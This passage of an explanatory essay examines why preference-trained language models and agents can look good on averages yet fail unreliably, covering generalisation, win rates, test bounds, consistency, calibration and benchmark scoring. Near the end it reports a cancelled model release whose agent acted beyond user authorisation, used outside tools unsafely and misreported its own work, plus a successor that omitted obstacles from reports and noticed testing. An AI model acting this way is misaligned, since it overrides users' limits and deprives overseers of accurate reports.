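Ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many prompts halve the limit.

The proof depends on a condition called feature coverage. Suppose the features of the tenant's emails include whether a draft asks for a repair and whether it says when someone will be at home. Coverage fails if all the training prompts are about broken lights in a shared hallway, because no draft needs to give times and none does. The policy would then behave the same in training whatever the weight on giving times. When a tenant later asks for an email about a boiler inside her flat, some drafts give times and others don't, and training has not determined how the model should treat that difference.

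The strongest version of the condition requires the answers to the training prompts to vary in every direction that the features allow. If they do, training on enough prompts recovers the true weights exactly. Li, Yi and colleagues consider this version unrealistic because real prompts are not varied enough. Their main result requires only that, as the dataset grows, the part of any answer's features outside the directions already covered shrinks towards zero.

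That makes the common advice to use varied prompts more precise, since a million prompts about hallway lights would not help with boilers. But the theorem leaves out most of what makes generalisation hard in practice. It assumes that training uses the true reward, so it does not account for the reward model's errors. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so it does not apply to a move from chat to tools, or from label A to label B. Finally, the proof requires the features of the possible answers to a prompt to be linearly independent, so there can be no more answers than features, but a language model can write far more.

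### Whether broader training helps

There is good evidence that training in more settings helps behaviour carry over. Supervised training on news as well as Reddit closed most of the gap between the two, and Mu and colleagues' model recovered after training with its new harness. On alignment, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on a broad set of safety-relevant environments improved generalisation, and warns developers not to assume that standard RLHF data will keep generalising as well as it has.

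The mixture of policies suggests why training in more settings helps and why it may still not be enough. With six settings, a model might start as a mixture of all 64 patterns of answering in some and refusing in others. Training it to answer in one setting removes the 32 patterns that refuse there. Training in three leaves eight patterns, only one of which also answers in the other three settings. All eight earn the same reward, so the reward alone can't favour that one. Barzdukas and colleagues built a similar six-setting model, and after training in three settings it consistently refused in the remaining three.

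Their analysis shows that, among policies that earn the same top reward, those that start with more weight grow faster. So a model's behaviour in settings it was not trained on depends heavily on what it was like before fine-tuning. This may be why transfer often works. InstructGPT, for example, presumably did not start with a policy of obeying requests in English and ignoring them in French, because little in ordinary text would have taught it to do that.

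Another option is to change the model before fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between the original training and fine-tuning, in which the model read synthetic documents discussing the developer's written specification for its behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. The extra stage also substantially reduced agentic misalignment. Anthropic reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about a well-behaved AI cut agentic misalignment by more than a factor of three, although this material was unrelated to the test scenarios. Both results come from Anthropic or its fellows programme.

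No training set can include settings that do not exist yet. In their last experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with the years 2024 to 2027. Training the model on questions from 2025 improved its answers for that year, but it still did badly on 2026 and 2027. After further training on 2026, it still did badly on 2027. A developer who retrained such a model every year on the latest tasks would see it improve each time, then do badly again when the next year began.

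## Why a high average preference score does not show reliability

Retraining can prepare a model for new kinds of prompt, but models also fail on kinds they were trained on. Developers often summarize a model's quality as a win rate, but someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know how often it fails outright, how bad the failures are and whether it would behave the same way tomorrow.

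### What a win rate leaves out

Suppose two models draft emails for tenants, and judges compare each with an older model on 100 requests. Model A wins 85 comparisons, the same share that InstructGPT won against GPT-3. Fourteen of its 15 losses are slightly clumsy emails, but in the other it tells a tenant to stop paying rent until the landlord fixes the boiler, which could get her evicted. Model B wins 80 comparisons, and all 20 of its losses are slightly clumsy emails.

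A has the higher win rate, although it failed badly on 1% of requests and B never did. Correcting A's advice about rent would raise its win rate to 86% at most. The bad email might even have counted as a win if the older model's email was worse, since a comparison only records which answer was better.

Suppose each win saves a tenant one minute and each bad failure wastes a working day, or 480 minutes. Model A then saves an average of 0.85 minutes per request but wastes an average of 4.8. Engineers usually calculate risk this way, multiplying the probability of a failure by its severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product to score how safely agents behave. It leaves this safety score out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes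 a catastrophe the other 1%.

Win rates and failure rates often improve together. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that RLHF, RLAIF and DPO have reduced hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts, and post-training made GPT-4 more factual. The same report warns that GPT-4 is "not fully reliable". Preference training has reduced many failures, but researchers know this because they counted the failures separately from the win rates.

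A change that users might like can also increase errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to sound warmer raised their error rates on four tests by 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points. The original rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The researchers trained for warmth directly and did not test the effect of preference data, but judges who like a warm tone could push a model in the same direction.

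### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a developer tries a model on 300 independent requests and finds no bad failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For n tests:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 tests, the limit is about 1%. A model at that limit would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. The true failure rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 tests can't show that.

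Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 tests. They also cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not demonstrate a rate that low, so engineers also analyse how each part can fail and require flight software to behave the same way every time. Nobody can yet analyse a language model in that much detail, so tests have to provide more of the evidence.

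The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A developer learns much less from 300 rewordings of one request than from 300 different requests. The limit also does not apply to kinds of requests that the test left out.

### Failures over many steps

Reliability matters more when a model acts as an agent, because one task can involve many steps. If an agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a 20-step task with this probability:

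$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If a task has 20 independent steps and a model must get all of them right, small improvements per step matter a lot. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the success rate for the whole task from 36% to 67%. To complete 95% of such tasks, the model would have to succeed at about 99.7% of steps.

Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that tests its own work can catch and correct mistakes, which makes 36% too pessimistic. But an agent that misreads the request at the start may get every later step wrong.

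METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, it put this time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but only about 3 hours for 80%. (METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.)

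If the agent were equally likely to fail in each hour of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The measured 80% horizon is shorter, probably because some fairly short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to length. Even at an 80% success rate, the agent fails one task in five, which is too many for most unchecked work.

### Running the same task again

Two very different agents can have the same average success rate. For example, agent A might always solve the same 60% of tasks and always fail the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task.

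| | Average success | At least one success in five runs | Five successes in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Researchers call the last two measures pass@5 and pass^5. Agent B is more useful if a program can check the answers, because the agent can keep trying until one passes. Agent A is easier to depend on, since users can learn which tasks to give it.

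To measure this difference, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task t several times, recorded the share of successes p̂_t and averaged over T tasks:

$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

Agent A would score 1, and agent B would score about 0.04 over many runs. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They used 165 general tasks, many of which required web browsing or handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. Consistency was low for all the models. A combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only a little over that period, even though accuracy rose considerably.

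Some parts of reliability did improve. The newest models broke rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Most models also handled it well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors. Many had more trouble when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

A high consistency score does not imply success, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary because they have more ways to solve a task. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would score 0.96, so high enough accuracy does produce consistency. The study covered only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each.

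*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also reports that repeated runs often differ. Across repeated runs of 50 agent tasks, results varied on 18% of tasks for one model and 46% for another. The average score hardly changed, because better results on some tasks offset worse results on others. The amount of variation was also hard to estimate. In a separate set of runs on 87 tasks, including the same 50, the second model's results varied on only 25%.

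Vague instructions cause some of the variation but not all of it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that clarifying a task made agents more reliable, but that they could still behave inconsistently when the task was clear, possibly because an agent chooses a different plan each time and some plans are more likely to fail.

A single run can be misleading. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent doing AI research occasionally performed very well, but on the main task it beat the strongest baseline it was given in only 1 of 15 full runs. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve models used to automate medical assessment, found that several were flawless on some of their three runs and failed completely on others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, for coding agents tested on 500 software problems, detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes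 about 9 runs and a gain of 1 point takes about 36.

Failures are often concentrated on certain prompts, so calculations that assume independent failures underestimate how often a model handles every variant of a prompt. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded 96% of the time on one type of constraint and handled all ten variants of a prompt 88% of the time. If its failures had been independent, the second figure would have been 66%.

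### Wrong answers to easy questions

People can work around a model's failures more easily if they know where to expect them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether there is a range of easy questions on which users can trust models. (This is a different Zhou from the lead author of LIMA.) They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a conference schedule. They measured each question's difficulty by asking people how likely the average person was to get it wrong.

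The researchers sorted answers into correct, wrong and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that didn't answer the question. Tuned models were correct more often than base models and less sensitive to wording. But they avoided questions much less, and more of their answers were wrong. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question.

No model family had a range of easy questions that it could be relied on to answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers and then watches it fail to add 3913 and 92. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, so they did not make up for the models' errors. They judged answers reliably only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

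Whether this means lower reliability depends partly on what one counts. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern in the study's results.

| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Avoided | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 38% |
| Tuned model | 60 | 2 | 38 | 39% | 95% |

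Zhou and colleagues emphasise the last column, which shows that when the tuned model can't answer a question correctly, it almost always gives a plausible wrong answer. But the previous column favours the tuned model, because the answers it gives are more likely to be correct.

Much of the base models' avoidance also didn't reflect caution, as with GPT-3's reply to the request for a frog story. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that when tuned models did avoid a question, they more often gave a reply such as "I don't know." Preference training can't explain the whole pattern, since the tuned BLOOM models had received only instruction tuning.

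The study tested no model newer than GPT-4 from 2023 and left out models that reason at length or use tools. Such models avoid some of the mistakes on easy tasks. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counted letters reliably.

More recently, OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Terra on prompts chosen to cause errors. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), its error rate at low reasoning effort was 16.7%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. At maximum effort it was 4.3%, 18 points lower than the older model's. These are large improvements, but they come from the developer's own test and don't show how often the model errs in ordinary use or whether it now answers easy questions reliably, which was the central issue for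 Zhou and colleagues.

Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that bigger models still become less reliable in one respect, because their mistakes multiply faster within an answer. This is a single researcher's preprint, and some of its main figures come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it is weak evidence about the leading systems.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

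A model that sometimes errs is safer to use if its confidence shows which answers to check. It is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence c, a share c are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

For example, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared models on multiple-choice questions for US medical students. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

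The GPT-4 report also found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that its calibration was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's plots and say the change in training objective is the likely reason.

Suppose a model can't tell two groups of questions apart. The answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. A base model's loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 70%. Now train it with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and a KL penalty with β = 0.1. Answering A earns 0.7 on average and answering B earns 0.3, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by this factor:

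$$e^{(0.7 - 0.3)/0.1} = e^4 \approx 55$$

The probability of answer A rises from 70% to 99%, but A is still correct only 70% of the time. The policy receives more reward, but its probabilities no longer match its chance of being right.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation with three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

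Post-training can also improve calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size tested. When calibration does get worse, developers can correct much of the error afterwards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a smaller pretrained model to adjust another model's confidence, which reduced GPT-4o's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

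Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Recent models gave better calibrated ratings, especially Claude. On the general tasks, though, recent models were no better than earlier ones at rating their successes above their failures. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

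### How scoring rewards guesses

Some false statements come from the original training. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not learned it can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets 4 right and 36 wrong, and scores 64. A developer who chose by score would choose the model that guesses.

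Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then gains from answering only when its expected score is positive:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

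With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the score of the model that guesses falls from 64 to 28. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

Comparisons can create the same incentive. A judge who can't check a birthday may prefer a specific date to an honest "I don't know". In the tenth benchmark, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a scale. Kalai and colleagues suspect that an admission of ignorance could still score below a decent answer containing a false claim.

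The arithmetic shows that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but not how much this has affected any particular model. Developers also train on other signals, and rewarding uncertainty can make a model hedge too much, as in InstructGPT's answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

### A model that finished more tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it was more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

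Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between persistence and restraint. An agent that gives up at every obstacle is of little use, but one that always finds a way around may ignore a limit the user meant to set. A test that measured only completed tasks would have counted more persistence as an improvement.

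These accounts rely mainly on one Wall Street Journal report and give no failure rates, so readers can't tell from them how often the model overstepped. They do show that OpenAI was willing to hold back a more capable model because of its behavior.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes from the model's system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

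Doing about as well as an earlier model is a relative result, like a win rate, so it is reassuring only if the earlier model was good enough. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, tests will underestimate how often it fails in use, even if they count its failures accurately.

### Evidence for a claim of reliability

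A housing charity that wants an agent to write and send emails for tenants first has to decide what the agent will handle, for example repair requests in English but not eviction cases. It should then test the agent with the same tools and permissions as the real service, since good behaviour in chat may not carry over to an agent with access to email.

The charity also has to define failure without comparing one model with another. An invented appointment, a false claim about the law and an email sent without permission are failures even if another model would have done worse. Some developers already publish tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, on behaviour when a search tool is broken and on conversations that users flagged for errors.

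If the charity tests 3,000 different requests and finds no serious failures, the upper limit is 0.1%. Running 600 requests five times each also gives 3,000 results, and it shows how consistent the agent is, but it says less about the overall failure rate. If a share ρ of the variation in results comes from differences between requests, n requests with K runs each are worth about this many independent tests:

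$$\frac{nK}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

For one model in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ρ was 0.78. At that value, the 3,000 results would be equivalent to about 730 independent tests, and the upper limit would be roughly 0.4%.

Testing on a random sample of ordinary requests can also miss rare but dangerous failures. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 mentions a smell of gas, and the agent fails to recommend calling the emergency line in 20% of these cases. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about three such messages and have a 55% chance of showing no failures. Over a million requests, the agent would fail to direct about 200 tenants in danger to the emergency line. A test of 300 messages about gas would show about 60 failures.

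The acceptable failure rate depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working alone. The charity could start by having a caseworker approve each email. That helps only if the caseworker can spot errors, and people who check answers often miss convincing mistakes.

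The charity has to keep monitoring the service once it is running, because tenants' requests change and developers update their models. Tenants won't complain about errors they don't notice, so the charity should also check emails chosen at random. At 60 a week, checking as many as in the original test would take almost a year, and the count would have to start again whenever the model changed.
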